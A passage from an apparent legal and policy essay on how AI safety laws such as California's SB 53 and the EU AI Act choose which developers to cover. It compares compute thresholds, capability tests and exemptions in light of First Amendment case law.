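This growth would help the states in one respect, because a law that covers a hundred developers looks less like an attack on a few than one that covers a dozen. But it would weaken the argument that the law burdens no more speech than necessary. By 2030, a model trained with 10^26 operations might be ordinary and well understood, yet its developer would still have to publish a report on it. A more efficient model below the threshold might be more dangerous. Weil and Arnold's group call an error in both directions "truly unfortunate, but entirely plausible".

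### Would a different trigger do better?

The alternatives that track danger most closely tend to create new problems under the First Amendment.

| Trigger | Fit with the risk | New speech problem |
|---|---|---|
| Test of help with weapons | Closest to the danger, but the result comes only after training | Coverage depends on the model's answers |
| Score on broad ability tests | Allows for better algorithms, but may miss narrow, dangerous models | Officials choose which subjects count |
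| Number of users | Measures reach, but one user may be enough for a catastrophe | Little, since it ignores content |
| Compute first, then a capability test | Better than compute alone | Same as for the test, but for fewer developers |
| Compute, with regular revision | Good if the revisions keep up | Little, unless officials can pick out developers |
| Share of the largest training run | Follows the frontier, but drops models that are still dangerous | Keeps the regulated group small |

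Capability tests also have practical limits. A state can't use one to impose duties before training, because there is no model to test yet. The California experts wrote that it was still unclear which evaluations were trustworthy enough. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests for known dangers miss unknown ways a model might go wrong, and gives this as one reason to prefer compute thresholds. The paper suggests that broad tests of ability might avoid some of this difficulty. A regulator can score a broad test without deciding which information is too dangerous to give out, so such a test would also be easier to defend as content-neutral.

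Combining triggers can narrow or widen a law's coverage, depending on whether a developer must meet all of them or just one. SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on developers that meet both the 10^26-operation threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold, so the revenue test adds to the gaps in coverage. If either high compute or high capability were enough, the law would cover models like DeepSeek's.

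The European Union uses a flexible version of this approach. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but regulators may also consider benchmark results, data size and the number of business users. A scientific panel can also alert them to models that the threshold does not cover. This probably fits the risk better than any single number. In the United States, however, an official with the power to designate particular developers could use it against a critic, the danger that concerned the Court in the newspaper tax cases.

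Exemptions, too, could make a law more sensible but harder to defend in court. Weil and Arnold's group suggest that legislators consider exemptions for small businesses, open-source developers, social service providers and others, or a process for exempting a model after months of harmless use. Each would give a challenger another favored speaker to point to, and in *Williams-Yulee* Roberts thought it important that Florida's rule was not "riddled with exceptions".

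Regularly updating the threshold would improve the law's fit at the lowest legal risk, because changing 10^26 to another number introduces no new category of speaker or subject. Weil and Arnold's group say that updating is perhaps the most important part of an AI policy. They recommend scheduled reviews and a clause that states the law's purpose, for example by limiting future changes to the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a named risk. That clause would also give a court a neutral explanation for each new number.

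Under SB 53, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, but only the Legislature can change the threshold. This keeps one official from controlling who is covered, but it could hurt California in court. If the department reported that 10^26 no longer identified the riskiest models and the Legislature did nothing, a challenger could cite the state's own report as evidence that the threshold no longer fit the law's purpose.
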